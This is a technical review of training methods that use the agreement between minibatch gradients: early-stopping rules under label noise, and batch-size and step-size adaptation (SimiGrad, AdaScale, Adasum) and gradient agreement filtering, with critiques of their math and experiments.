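In three of the four settings, stopping based on the cosine was worse than not stopping early. This is strong evidence against using a falling cosine as a stopping signal, because agreement between batches also falls during useful learning. Gradient disparity beat cross-validation in all four settings, and its error on the mislabeled MNIST images was 16.7%.

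In an outside comparison, however, cross-validation did better on average than both gradient disparity and the evidence-based criterion for two-layer networks on MNIST. *Intersection of Parallels as an Early Stopping Criterion* (Vardasbi, de Rijke and Dehghani, 2022) tested linear and two-layer networks at many learning rates, with half the labels random in the image datasets. The researchers also proposed their own rule, which trains two copies of a network from different starting weights and stops when the cosine distance between the copies' weights falls below 0.2. It did significantly better than the other methods in five of six cases, but they don't expect it to work as well in deeper networks.

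A stopping rule can also work without gradients. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, count how many training examples change predicted class from one epoch to the next, and stop training at the first minimum of a moving average of this count. On CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise, this gave 81.6% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for early stopping with the best of four validation-set sizes. Like gradient disparity, the method needs no validation set, so it benefits from training on all the data.

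### Model gradient similarity

An example's loss gradient depends on how the weights affect the network's output and on how the output affects the loss. The second factor shrinks as the network fits the example, so loss gradients fade late in training. Szolnoky, Andersson and colleagues (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Regularisation for Neural Networks Through Model Gradient Similarity*, leave it out. For a network with a single output f, they compute

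K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

for pairs of inputs x and x′. A small step on x changes the output for x′ in proportion to K(x, x′). The labels influence K only through the weights.

To monitor training, they arrange these values in a matrix and track its trace and determinant. They interpret lower values as greater similarity. This is doubtful for the trace, which is the sum of the squared gradient lengths and doesn't compare different inputs. Two identical gradients of length 10 have a trace of 200, while two perpendicular gradients of length 1 have a trace of 2. The determinant depends on direction, and is 0 for the identical pair and 1 for the perpendicular pair, but it also grows with gradient length.

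When Szolnoky and colleagues trained AlexNet on a small set of blurred and partly mislabeled MNIST images, both measures levelled off as test accuracy peaked, then rose as accuracy declined. This supports using the measures to monitor overfitting, but the team did not test a stopping rule based on them. They added the trace to the loss as a penalty instead. With 3,000 images and 80% of the labels randomly flipped, a small network trained with the penalty ended at 74.5% accuracy. Without any penalty, the network peaked at 62.4% and ended at 23.9%, so even stopping at the peak would have given lower accuracy than the penalty did. Computing the penalty takes more work than common methods such as weight decay.

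### When these signals fail

Lowering the learning rate can look like overfitting. It reduces the signal relative to the noise through the temperature effect, so the cosine falls and the evidence-based criterion comes closer to stopping training. Gradient disparity doesn't depend on the signal, but it could also rise, since Faghri and colleagues found that the noise itself grew after learning-rate cuts.

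Weight decay can add to this. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) shows that in a layer followed by normalization, weight decay of strength λ at learning rate η pulls the ratio of gradient length to weight length towards √(2λ/η). Cutting the learning rate to a quarter therefore doubles that value. In a language model with 120 million weights trained on 200 billion tokens, the gradient length more than doubled late in training as the learning rate fell. Since noise dominates such gradients, the distance between two batch gradients would roughly double as well. Reducing the weight decay in proportion to the learning rate removed most of the rise and lowered the loss, which suggests that the training settings caused the rise rather than overfitting.

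Keeping the learning rate steady doesn't always prevent this. *ScheduleFree+* (2026), which studies training without a learning-rate schedule, found that gradient length more than doubled with a weight decay of 0.05 but was more stable with 0.002.

These rules also help little when training sees each example only once, because the loss on each batch before the update is already an unbiased estimate of the loss on unseen data. Language-model gradients also stay noisy near a minimum because text is partly unpredictable, so a large distance or a low cosine between batch gradients is normal at that point and doesn't indicate memorization.

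The rules can also stop training while the loss is still improving through many weak steps. Suppose again that every weight has a signal-to-noise ratio, Gₖ²/σₖ², of 0.0001 and the dataset has 50,000 examples, so that a small step lowers the test loss by 83% as much as the training loss. With batches of 128, the evidence-based ratio averages 1.013, and the agreement between batches is about 0.013 if the weights are equally noisy. Both values are close to what pure noise would give. With the full dataset as one batch, however, the ratio averages 6, well above the stopping threshold of 1. Averaging the gradients of many batches before computing the ratio would reveal this signal, whereas averaging the ratios, as Mahsereci and colleagues do, only makes them less variable.

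Even a perfect detector of memorization wouldn't always give the right stopping time. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* analyzes a simple setting in which some labels are random and the rest follow a linear rule. Test error is sometimes lowest partway through training and sometimes keeps falling until the model has fitted every random label, depending on the balance between the part of the model that learns the rule and the part that can fit individual labels. Choosing when to stop would still require validation data.

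## SimiGrad, AdaScale and Adasum: changing the batch size or the step

A low cosine between batch gradients shows that the batches are small compared with the noise scale, but it is a poor reason to stop training. One response is to use more data for each update. When many devices share the work, another is to take a larger step along their combined gradient than one device should take along its own. SimiGrad adjusts the batch size, AdaScale adjusts the learning rate, and Adasum changes how the devices' gradients are combined. All three made very large batches usable in their developers' experiments, but SimiGrad and Adasum look less impressive against well-tuned baselines.

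### Holding the cosine at a target

*SimiGrad* (Qin, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2021) splits the devices of a data-parallel run into two equal groups. Each group averages its gradients, which gives the gradients of two half-batches at the same weights. If their cosine is below a chosen target γ (not the momentum coefficient here), the method increases the batch size by 10%, and if it is above the target, the method decreases the batch size by 10%. By default it does this after every update. It also multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of the new batch size to the old one.

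Holding the cosine at a target keeps the batch at a fixed multiple of the noise scale. Each group processes B/2 examples, so γ = 1/(1 + 2B_simple/B). Solving for the total batch size gives

B = 2γ/(1 − γ) × B_simple

The last two columns below use the 2018 hyperbola and assume that the critical batch size equals the noise scale.

| Target γ | Total batch ÷ noise scale | Examples ÷ minimum | Steps ÷ minimum |
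|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 1.2 | 5.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 9 | 1.1 |

Raising the target from 0.5 to 0.8 would save a quarter of the steps and triple the number of examples.

The square-root rule for the learning rate doesn't fit every target. For plain gradient descent at a constant noise scale, the 2018 formula for the best step implies that the learning rate should grow as the batch size to the power 1 − ρ, where ρ is the agreement between two batches of the full size. That exponent is about 0.82 at a target of 0.1 and 0.11 at a target of 0.8. It equals one half, the exponent in the square-root rule, only at a target of one third.

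Measuring the cosine takes little time. For BERT-Large, which has 340 million weights, the extra communication and arithmetic took 10 to 15 milliseconds per update on 16 GPUs, compared with 441 milliseconds to compute the gradient of a batch of about 8,000 examples. The gradient takes longer to compute for larger batches, but the overhead stays the same.

Qin and colleagues prefer the cosine to OpenAI's estimate of the noise scale, which they found very noisy on 16 GPUs. Much of that noise comes from dividing by a small difference, which a cosine avoids. But the cosine can also be estimated from the squared lengths of the microbatch gradients and of their mean, without averaging each group separately. This uses the data slightly better because it includes every pair of microbatches. With eight devices, comparing two groups of four uses only 16 of the 28 pairs, so under pure noise the standard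 deviation of the inner product is about a third larger.

### An error in the printed algorithm

The algorithm printed in the SimiGrad paper does the opposite of what the paper's text describes. It multiplies the batch size by 0.9 when the cosine is below the target and by 1.1 otherwise. Shrinking the batch lowers the cosine further, so the printed rule would keep shrinking it until it reached the lower limit. If the cosine started above the target, the batch would grow to the upper limit.

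The text instead describes adjusting the batch size to bring the cosine as close to the target as possible, and the BERT experiments fit this version. With no limits on batch size, the average batch grew with the target, from about 60,000 examples at 0.6 to 75,000 at 0.7 and 91,000 at 0.8. Under the printed rule, a higher target would make the batch more likely to shrink. Qin's instructions for the *SimiGrad* code also describe the setting as a similarity target. The printed inequality is almost certainly a mistake, and anyone implementing the method from the paper should reverse it.

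At a constant noise scale, the formula predicts that raising the target from 0.6 to 0.8 would make the batch 2.7 times as large, but the average batch grew by only about 50%. This may be because a run with larger batches makes fewer updates, so it uses more of its data while the loss is high, when the noise scale is lower.

### SimiGrad's results

The scores below are test accuracy for the image classifiers and F1 on SQuAD, a question-answering test, for BERT-Large. LAMB is a version of Adam, designed for large batches, that rescales each layer's update. Warmup means raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training.

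| Training run | Average batch | Updates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fixed batch | 128 | 78,125 | 94.28% |
| CIFAR-10, SimiGrad, γ = 0.1 | 1,963 | 5,094 | 94.33% |
| ImageNet, fixed batch | 2,048 | 56,250 | 76.56% |
| ImageNet, SimiGrad, γ = 0.1 | 4,952 | 23,284 | 76.85% |
| ImageNet, hand-tuned large batch | 16,384 | 7,038 | 75.3% |
| ImageNet, SimiGrad, γ = 0.4 | 16,456 | 7,007 | 75.71% |
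| BERT-Large, published LAMB result | 59,542 | 8,599 | 90.58 |
| BERT-Large, SimiGrad with warmup, γ = 0.5 | 77,831 | 5,620 | 90.69 |
| BERT-Large, SimiGrad with warmup, γ = 0.8 | 127,711 | 3,425 | 89.82 |
| BERT-Large, fixed batch, no warmup | 4,096 | 106,793 | 86.9 |
| BERT-Large, SimiGrad, no warmup, γ = 0.8 | 91,530 | 4,779 | 90.39 |

The CIFAR-10 run provides little evidence about adapting the batch size. Qin and colleagues capped the batch at 2,048 images, and it averaged 1,963, so it stayed near the cap for almost the whole run. A constant batch of 2,048 might have done equally well with the same increase in learning rate.

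The learning-rate schedule probably helped to keep the batch at the cap. It divided the learning rate by ten after 80 passes through the data and again after 120. On a plateau of plain gradient descent, the cosine between batch gradients depends on the learning rate and the curvature but not on the batch size. After each cut, SimiGrad could then restore the cosine only by returning the learning rate to its previous value, which under the square-root rule requires a batch 100 times as large. Real networks are only roughly on such a plateau, but an upper limit on the batch size is a sensible precaution with any schedule that lowers the learning rate.

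For BERT-Large, SimiGrad with a target of 0.5 beat the published LAMB score by 0.11 with 35% fewer updates and 15% fewer examples. The saving in updates is more convincing than the difference in score, which is too small to mean much. Two runs without warmup, both with a target of 0.7, differed by 0.65, scoring 90.87 with a cap of about 128,000 examples and 90.22 without one.

The comparison without warmup is harder to interpret. The run with a fixed batch of 4,096 kept an untuned learning-rate schedule, while SimiGrad raised the learning rate along with the batch size. SimiGrad's higher score may therefore come from the better learning rate.

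Qin and colleagues also calculated how much time the larger batches would save on clusters of 32, 512 and 2,048 GPUs. Their estimates range from 24% to 40% and come from a formula for computation and communication time rather than from timed runs on those clusters.

### AdaScale's learning-rate gain

Suppose a developer has tuned a learning-rate schedule for one worker with batches of size B, then increases the number of workers to S. A common rule multiplies the learning rate by S and divides the number of updates by S. This works when noise dominates the gradients. But if all the workers had identical gradients, the extra ones would add no information, and a step S times as long could overshoot.

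Johnson, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in *AdaScale SGD*, multiply the learning rate by a gain that depends on the noise:

r = ( |G|² + tr(Σ)/B ) / ( |G|² + tr(Σ)/(SB) )

The numerator is the expected squared length of one worker's gradient, and the denominator is that of the average over all S workers. Dividing both by the numerator expresses the gain through the agreement ρ between two workers' gradients:

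r = S / (1 + (S − 1)ρ)

The gain is S when the gradients are perpendicular and 1 when they are identical. For 16 workers, it is about 11 at ρ = 0.03 and 1.9 at ρ = 0.5.

The same gain follows from the 2018 noise model. If curvature is equal in every direction, the best step along a batch gradient is ε_max times the agreement at that batch size. By the Spearman–Brown formula, combining S batches raises the agreement from ρ to Sρ/(1 + (S − 1)ρ). The best step for S workers is therefore r times the best step for one.

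| Agreement between two workers | Best step, one worker | Best step, 16 workers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3% of ε_max | 33% of ε_max | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 50% of ε_max | 94% of ε_max | 1.9 |

The best step is shorter when agreement is low than when it is high, even with 16 workers. But adding workers lengthens the best step far more when agreement is low, because averaging has more noise to cancel. At the single-worker learning rate, 16 workers would process 16 times as much data but, on average, move the weights no further along the true gradient than one worker would. Gradient agreement filtering responds to low agreement in the opposite way, by skipping the update.

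The gain can't exceed 1/ρ, however many workers there are. *LESSER* (2026), a paper on choosing fine-tuning data for language models, reports a median cosine of 0.81 between random batches of 128 examples across 20 combinations of model and task. At that cosine, the gain is at most 1.23, so adding workers would justify only a slightly longer step.

AdaScale needs only the two squared lengths that also give the noise scale, one for the workers' gradients and one for their mean. The gain is the first divided by the second, after each is averaged over time. In the earlier example with eight devices, they were 41 and 6, so the gain is 6.8. If the squared length of the mean varies between 5.5 and 6.5, the gain varies only between 7.5 and 6.3, far less than the estimated noise scale does.

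The gain also determines how fast training moves through its schedule. An update with a gain of 11 counts as 11 single-worker updates, and training ends when the total reaches the length of the original schedule. Gradients agree most at the start of training, so the gain begins low and then rises. This reproduces the learning-rate warmup that developers otherwise add by hand.

Johnson and colleagues prove a convergence bound for a constant single-worker learning rate η, assuming that the noise has a limited variance and that the squared gradient is large wherever the loss is far from its minimum. With AdaScale, the bound on the final loss is the same as for one worker. Multiplying the learning rate by S instead raises the noise-related part of the bound by a factor of

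(2 − ηβ) / (2 − Sηβ)

where β is an upper limit on the curvature. If ηβ = 0.1, this factor is 4.75 for 16 workers, and the bound no longer applies at 20.

### AdaScale's results

Johnson and colleagues tested AdaScale on five tasks using gradient descent with momentum. The table gives average scores over five runs at the largest number of workers they tried. Linear scaling multiplies the learning rate by S after a warmup. Because linear scaling makes fewer updates than AdaScale, they also tested it with as many updates as AdaScale.

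| Task and score | Workers | One worker | AdaScale | Linear scaling | Linear scaling, AdaScale's number of updates | AdaScale's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 64 | 94.1% | 93.9% | 76.6% | 93.0% | 28 |
| ImageNet, accuracy | 128 | 76.4% | 76.5% | 73.3% | 75.5% | 62 |
| Speech recognition, word accuracy | 32 | 79.6% | 80.3% | diverged | diverged | 20 |
| Translation, BLEU | 128 | 27.2 | 27.4 | diverged | diverged | 72 |
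| Object detection, mean average precision | 128 | 80.2% | 81.4% | diverged | diverged | 51 |

AdaScale kept nearly the same quality on every task, even where linear scaling failed completely. AdaScale's advantage mostly disappeared with fewer workers. On ImageNet with 16 workers, for example, AdaScale and linear scaling with the same number of updates both reached 76.5%. The speech results fit the theory less well, because the final training loss rose from 2.03 with one worker to 8.43 with 32, even though word accuracy improved.

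The average gains also show that the workers' gradients were only weakly aligned. Solving the formula for ρ gives about 0.008 for ImageNet batches of 256 images, which corresponds to a noise scale of about 30,000. The same calculation with 16 workers gives a noise scale of about 21,000. Both are close to the average of 30,000 that McCandlish and colleagues measured. This is good evidence that the noise model describes ImageNet training well, since the two teams used it for different purposes.

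The larger batches used data less efficiently. At the scales in the table, AdaScale processed 1.6 to 2.5 times as many examples as training with one worker did. Even so, 128 workers needed only 7,290 updates on ImageNet, compared with 451,000 for one.

In these experiments, linear scaling with batches of about 16,400 images reached 75.6% on ImageNet after 7,040 updates, almost the same as SimiGrad's 75.71% after 7,007. AdaScale reached 76.5%, but it used 11,200 updates and 59% more images. SimiGrad may therefore have beaten its own hand-tuned baseline because that baseline was weak.

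AdaScale also worked when the number of workers changed during training. Johnson and colleagues increased the number from 32 to 64 and then to 128 during an ImageNet run, and accuracy was 76.6%. Across 169 learning-rate schedules on CIFAR-10, they found that AdaScale with 16 workers gave similar accuracy to training with one worker. Searching directly for a 16-worker schedule gave worse results.

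Multiplying Adam's learning rate by the full gain r would make the step too large. Adam divides the gradient by its typical size, which averaging over S workers reduces by a factor of about √r. This division already lengthens the step by about √r, so the learning rate only needs to grow by another factor of about √r. When noise dominates, √r is close to √S, in line with the square-root rule for Adam.

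AdaptDL, a later training library, uses the noise scale to choose the batch size and AdaScale to set the learning rate. When Qin and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, it reached 93.07% accuracy with an average batch of 1,335, compared with 94.28% for the fixed batch of 128. Both runs processed 10 million images, which puts AdaScale at a disadvantage because it normally compensates for larger batches by processing more examples.

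Aach and colleagues list two other systems, Pollux and KungFu, that can choose the batch size from the noise scale during training. They also describe a diffusion-transformer project that used the noise scale to increase the batch size up to tenfold during the last 10% of training.

### Adding perpendicular gradients and averaging parallel ones

Maleki, Musuvathi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Distributed Training with Adaptive Summation*, build the adjustment into the way devices combine their gradients. For two gradients, their Adasum rule is

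Adasum(g₁, g₂) = ( 1 − g₁·g₂ / (2|g₁|²) ) g₁ + ( 1 − g₁·g₂ / (2|g₂|²) ) g₂

The rule adds perpendicular gradients, because their inner product is zero, and averages parallel ones. The table shows the result when g₁ is (1, 0) and g₂ also has length 1.

| g₂ | Cosine | Plain average | Adasum | Adasum ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0.8, 0.4) | (1.12, 0.56) | 1.4 |
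| (0, 1) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.52, 1.04) | 2.6 |

When the gradients conflict, the result is even longer than their sum.

The formula comes from an attempt to imitate two updates made one after the other. After a step of size α on batch 1, the gradient of batch 2 is no longer g₂ but approximately g₂ − αH₂g₁, where H₂ contains the second derivatives of the loss on batch 2. Computing H₂ takes too much work, so Maleki and colleagues replace it with the outer product g₂g₂ᵀ. They also assume that α has its best value for batch 2, which under this approximation is 1/|g₂|². The corrected gradient is then

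g₂ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

The subtraction removes the progress on batch 2 that the step on batch 1 has already made. Repeating this with the batches in the opposite order and averaging the two results gives the Adasum formula.

The approximation is crude, because it applies to the average of many single-example outer products, while Adasum uses the outer product of one averaged gradient. The two can be very different when noise dominates. To test the formula, Maleki and colleagues computed the exact second derivatives for LeNet-5, a digit classifier, during training on 64 nodes. Adasum came closer than a plain sum to the result of applying the updates one after another. This supports the approximation for a very small network.

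For more than two devices, Adasum combines gradients in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. Combining two gradients of equal length with a cosine of c gives 2 − c times their average. AdaScale's gain for two workers is 2/(1 + c), which equals Adasum's factor at c = 0 and c = 1 and is slightly lower in between. For 16 gradients of equal length, with the same cosine between every pair, Adasum gives 13 times the average at a cosine of 0.03 and 2.7 times at 0.5. AdaScale's gains at these cosines are 11 and 1.9.

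In this symmetrical case, Adasum moves the weights in the same direction as a plain average and changes only the length of the step, which a well-chosen learning-rate schedule could also do. Adasum can do more when gradients differ in length or in how closely their directions match, or when that match differs between layers, since it treats each layer separately. With optimizers such as Adam, it combines the weight changes computed by each device's optimizer rather than the raw gradients.

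Maleki and colleagues also tracked the agreement between gradients in each layer while training ResNet-50 and BERT-Large on 64 GPUs. The gradients pointed in similar directions at first but soon became nearly perpendicular, except in some BERT layers, where they stayed similar throughout. Agreement rose sharply whenever the learning-rate schedule changed. The temperature effect predicts the opposite for a cut in the learning rate, and the paper does not explain the rise.

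### Adasum's results and later tests

The first ImageNet experiment trained ResNet-50 until it reached 74.9% accuracy. With batches of about 2,000 images, plain summing and Adasum both took 62 passes through the data. With batches of 16,000, Adasum took 69, while plain summing had not reached the target after 120. Adasum finished 2.3 times as fast with the larger batch as with the smaller one.

Plain summing failed more because of its settings than because of the method. Maleki and colleagues kept the default settings, whereas Johnson and colleagues reached 75.6% with linear scaling at about the same batch size. Maleki and colleagues' experiment shows that Adasum needs less tuning, but not that it beats a well-tuned sum.

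The reported batch of 64,000 images is the total across 16 GPUs, each of which made 16 local updates on batches of 256 before Adasum combined their weight changes. No single gradient was computed from all 64,000 images. On a slow network, communicating less often shortened training slightly, to 166 minutes from the 175 minutes it took when the GPUs communicated after every update.

The BERT-Large results are stronger evidence because the comparison includes LAMB. BERT training has a long phase on short texts and a shorter phase on long ones. The target was a SQuAD score of 90.5.

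| Method | Batch in phase 1 | Updates in phase 1 | Updates in phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 64,000 | did not reach the target | did not reach the target |
| Adam with Adasum | 64,000 | 7,039 | 1,563 |
| LAMB | 64,000 | 7,039 | 1,563 |
| LAMB with Adasum | 64,000 | 5,639 | 1,250 |
| LAMB with Adasum, shorter phase 1 | 64,000 | 5,039 | 1,563 |
| LAMB with Adasum, larger batch | 128,000 | 4,574 | 1,563 |

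Used with LAMB, Adasum reduced the total number of updates by up to 23% at the same batch size. The 30% reduction the paper highlights applies only to phase 1 of training. On 256 GPUs, the version with 20% fewer updates cut training time from 260 to 214 minutes.

LeNet-5 is small enough for a thorough search of learning rates, so the comparison is fairer. With two passes through the MNIST images and no retuning, plain summing failed on more than 8 GPUs, while Adasum still worked on 32. Even after a separate learning-rate search for each setup, Adasum was more accurate than plain summing on 16 and 32 GPUs, so its advantage there can't come only from an untuned baseline. However, the training schedule was deliberately as short as possible, which makes large batches harder to use.

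Maleki and colleagues added Adasum as an option to Horovod, an open-source library for distributed training, and reported gains on several production models. But when Choukroun, Azoulay and Kisilev (2024) tested Adasum for *Adaptive Consensus Gradients Aggregation for Scaled Distributed Training*, they saw no improvement over plain summing and left it out of their published comparisons.

The paper's own method, AdaCons, does nearly the opposite by giving more weight to gradients that agree with the average across workers, with weights that sum to one. On ImageNet it raised the final accuracy of ResNet-50 by about 1%, and on BERT-Large it reached the baseline's lowest loss 14% sooner. Each update took 4% to 5% longer.

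AdaCons doesn't contradict the case for longer steps when agreement is low. If all the gradients have the same length and agree equally well, it takes a plain average, however low the agreement. Its gains must therefore come from differences between workers, such as an unusual batch that skews the average. The average update doesn't necessarily point along the true gradient, because the weights depend on the same noisy gradients they multiply. Choukroun and colleagues call the result unbiased because the weights add up to one, but that doesn't remove this dependence.

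## Gradient agreement filtering: skipping updates when batches disagree

AdaScale and Adasum lengthen the averaged step when the workers' gradients are nearly perpendicular. *Beyond Gradient Averaging in Parallel Optimization* (Chaubard, Eddy and Kochenderfer, 2024) proposes the opposite, a method called gradient agreement filtering (GAF) that leaves out microbatch gradients that point in different directions and skips the update if none agrees with the first microbatch. In experiments on mislabeled images, GAF beat plain averaging by up to 19 percentage points. The gains are probably real in that setting, but the experiments don't show that agreement caused them, because a run that skips updates also trains less.

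### The algorithm

GAF acts on the microbatch gradients of one training step, before the devices average them:

1. Pick one microbatch at random. Its gradient starts a running sum g, and a counter c starts at 1.
2. Go through the other microbatches one by one, computing the cosine distance between each gradient and g.
3. If the distance is at most a threshold τ, add the gradient to g and increase c by 1. Otherwise ignore that gradient.
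4. If c is greater than 1 at the end, update the weights with g/c. If c is still 1, skip the update.

A skipped update leaves the optimizer and learning-rate schedule unchanged. Setting τ = 0.97 requires a cosine of at least 0.03, while τ = 2 accepts every gradient and gives a plain average. The printed pseudocode seems to place the update inside the loop over microbatches, but the text describes a single update after the loop.

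The result depends on which microbatch comes first. Suppose three gradients of length 1 are g₁ = (1, 0), g₂ = (0, 1) and g₃ = (0.6, 0.8), with τ = 0.97, and the filter starts with one of them and checks the other two in numerical order.

| First gradient | Next two checks | Resulting gradient |
|---|---|---|
| g₁ | rejects g₂ (distance 1), accepts g₃ (0.4) | (0.8, 0.4) |
| g₂ | rejects g₁ (distance 1), accepts g₃ (0.2) | (0.3, 0.9) |
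| g₃ | accepts g₁ (distance 0.4), accepts g₂ (0.55) | (0.53, 0.6) |

The first two results point 45° apart, although they come from the same data at the same weights. If g₃ were (−0.6, 0.8), starting from g₁ would skip the update, while starting from g₂ or g₃ would give (−0.3, 0.9). Chaubard and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest letting every device start its own sum and keeping the one with the most (or least) agreement, but they leave this to future work.

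The running sum also makes the filter less strict as it goes along. If any two microbatch gradients have an agreement of ρ, the cosine between a new gradient and the sum of c earlier ones is about

ρ√c / √(1 + (c − 1)ρ)

ignoring the fact that the filter selected the earlier ones. At ρ = 0.02, this is 0.02 for the second microbatch but 0.056 for the tenth, if the sum already contains nine. With τ = 0.97, a typical second gradient would fail the test and a typical tenth would pass it.

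Neither problem affects the published results, because the experiments used two microbatches on two GPUs. The cosine between two vectors doesn't depend on their order, so GAF simply averages the two gradients if their distance is at most τ and otherwise skips the update. The experiments therefore test skipping whole updates, but not whether GAF can remove a few bad gradients from a large group, which a run on hundreds of GPUs would need.

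### The measurements behind the rule

Chaubard and colleagues first measured cosine distances during ordinary training. They trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-100 and on CIFAR-100N-Fine, a version of the dataset with human-annotated labels, 40.2% of which are wrong. As training accuracy levelled off, the distance between microbatch gradients approached 1. Individual measurements reached 1.1 on CIFAR-100 and 1.6 on CIFAR-100N-Fine. Distances were also close to or above 1 for a ViT-L/16, a transformer with 300 million weights, on ImageNet.

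They argue that when training accuracy is near 100% and two microbatch gradients are perpendicular, at least one of them must be memorizing its own microbatch. To support this, they trained a ResNet-18 on random noise. It reached 100% training accuracy, while the cosine distance between microbatch gradients stayed above 0.96, and above 0.99 after the first few iterations. They conclude that skipping updates with a distance above 0.99 can prevent a network from overfitting to noise.

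The noise run shows that this network can memorize while its batch gradients hardly agree, but the argument depends on the converse, that low agreement indicates memorization. For microbatches of 100, a distance of 0.99 corresponds to a noise scale of about 10,000. The ImageNet classifier in OpenAI's 2018 experiments had an average noise scale of 30,000, which gives a distance of 0.997 between batches of 100, even though it was learning to recognize photographs. The distance can also be lower during memorization. The coherence that Chatterjee and Zielinski measured for AlexNet on random pixels corresponds to a distance of about 0.93, which would pass a threshold of 0.97.

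Distances were also near 1 at the very start of training, before the network could have memorized much. Chaubard and colleagues attribute these early distances instead to the network's lack of useful features, since each microbatch's gradient may push toward building them in a different place. Even if both explanations are correct, a fixed threshold would skip updates in both situations, including early updates that the network needs.

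Noise spread evenly over the network's 11 million weights does not explain the most extreme distances. A distance of 1.6 is a cosine of −0.6, and such noise would give a cosine much closer to zero. A few directions or examples probably dominated both gradients at that point in training, perhaps because the network had already fitted nearly all the other examples.

Even then, averaging need not harm either microbatch. If two gradients of length 1 have a cosine of −0.6, a small step of size η against their average changes the loss on each microbatch by

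−η (1 − 0.6)/2 = −0.2η

so both losses fall. For gradients of equal length, this holds at every distance below 2. One of the losses rises only if the lengths differ enough, for instance if one gradient is three times as long as the other.

Wrong labels do seem to reduce alignment. In *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, examples from CIFAR-10-N, which has human labeling errors, were consistently less aligned with the network's weights than examples from the clean dataset, and many more had negative alignment. But those scores are for single examples, while gradient agreement filtering accepts or rejects whole microbatches. If 40% of labels are wrong, a random microbatch of 100 almost always has between 25 and 55 wrong labels, so filtering can't do much to separate correct labels from wrong ones.

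### Results on mislabeled images

For CIFAR-100, Chaubard and colleagues changed a fixed share of the labels to random wrong classes and kept these errors throughout training. Each microbatch held 100 images, one per class. They trained a ResNet-18 for 500,000 iterations using gradient descent with momentum, and divided the learning rate by ten whenever validation performance stopped improving. For CIFAR-100N-Fine they used a ResNet-34. The table gives validation accuracy.

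| Wrong labels | Averaging | GAF | Reported gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | 63% | 0.2 |
| 5% | 58% | 61% | 3 |
| 15% | 53% | 60% | 7 |
| 20% | 50% | 58% | 8 |
| 30% | 40% | 54% | 14 |
| 40% | 38% | 53% | 15 |
| 50% | 33% | 48% | 15 |
| 60% | 20% | 39% | 19 |
| 75% | 11% | 13% | 2 |
| 40.2%, human errors (CIFAR-100N-Fine) | 52.1% | 61.4% | 9.3 |

The paper gives the largest gain as 18.2 points in the abstract, 18.4 in the discussion of the results, and 19 in the table, but these discrepancies are too small to matter. With clean labels, GAF had almost no effect, so its value depends on how it handles wrong labels.

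Training accuracy on CIFAR-100N-Fine is the best evidence that GAF limits memorization. With averaging, the network had fitted 100% of the training labels by 150,000 iterations. With GAF, it had fitted 59.6% after 600,000 iterations, close to the 59.8% of labels that were correct.

However, the match may be a coincidence. A network that fitted every correct label and no wrong ones would have a training accuracy of 59.8%, but one that fitted 70% of the correct labels and 44% of the wrong ones would have almost the same accuracy. Chaubard and colleagues report only the total, though they could have measured accuracy on correct and wrong labels separately, because the original CIFAR-100 labels show which training labels are wrong.

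### The baseline

An accuracy of 62% on clean CIFAR-100 is low. The ResNet-32 in the 2019 gradient noise convolution experiments averaged 71.4% without that method's late change, even though it was trained on batches of 8,192 images, which usually makes training harder.

The training settings may explain some of the gap. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) trains a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with more common settings, including a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0005 and 200 passes through the data. Chaubard and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.01, a tenth as high, and used a weight decay of 0.01, 20 times as strong. They also don't say whether they adapted the network to small images. The standard ResNet-18 is designed for larger images, and its first layers would shrink a CIFAR image from 32 by 32 to 8 by 8.

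Both methods used these settings, so the comparison is still fair in a narrow sense. But GAF might help less with better settings, and the paper doesn't describe any search over learning rates or weight decay for plain averaging.

The 9.3-point gain on CIFAR-100N-Fine comes from comparing both methods at microbatches of 100, but the averaging baseline worked best at 200. Chaubard and colleagues report that GAF was ahead at every size they tried, so it probably beat the best baseline too, but by less than 9.3 points.

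### Choosing the threshold

For each experiment, Chaubard and colleagues searched for the best τ among six values, from 0.95 to 1.05 in steps of 0.02. They report that τ = 1 worked best on clean labels, although 1 isn't one of the six, and that 0.97 worked best when some labels were wrong.

They appear to have chosen τ by validation accuracy and reported that same accuracy, with no separate test set. The best of six runs looks better than a typical run even if τ has no effect. If accuracy varied between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of six would beat the average by about 0.6 points, three times the gain on clean labels. This selection couldn't produce a gain of 15 or 19 points.

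The paper also reports one number per setting, with no repeated runs, so the 2-point gain at 75% wrong labels is hard to interpret. Other papers on label noise evaluate their methods more carefully. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) averages five runs of each experiment. *Moment-Guided Optimizers for Noisy Deep Learning* (2026) tests another consistency rule, a gate for Adam-style updates, on CIFAR-10 with flipped labels. It chooses the checkpoint with the best accuracy on held-out validation images and reports accuracy on separate test images. Within each random seed, it uses the same wrong labels for every optimizer.

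The threshold search provides some evidence for GAF. With 5% wrong labels, the gain disappeared as τ rose above 0.97 and the filter let more updates through, which suggests that the filtering affected the result. But the extra updates also meant more training, so we can't tell from the search whether agreement or the amount of training made the difference.

### How many updates did GAF skip?

Chaubard and colleagues don't report the share of skipped updates, which is the most important missing number, and the threshold alone doesn't determine it. If two gradients are pure noise, their cosine is equally likely to be positive or negative, so τ = 1 skips half the updates. With τ = 0.97, the share depends on how the noise is spread over the weights. If the cosine is roughly normal, GAF skips about 62% of updates when the standard deviation is 0.1 and 99.9% when it is 0.01.

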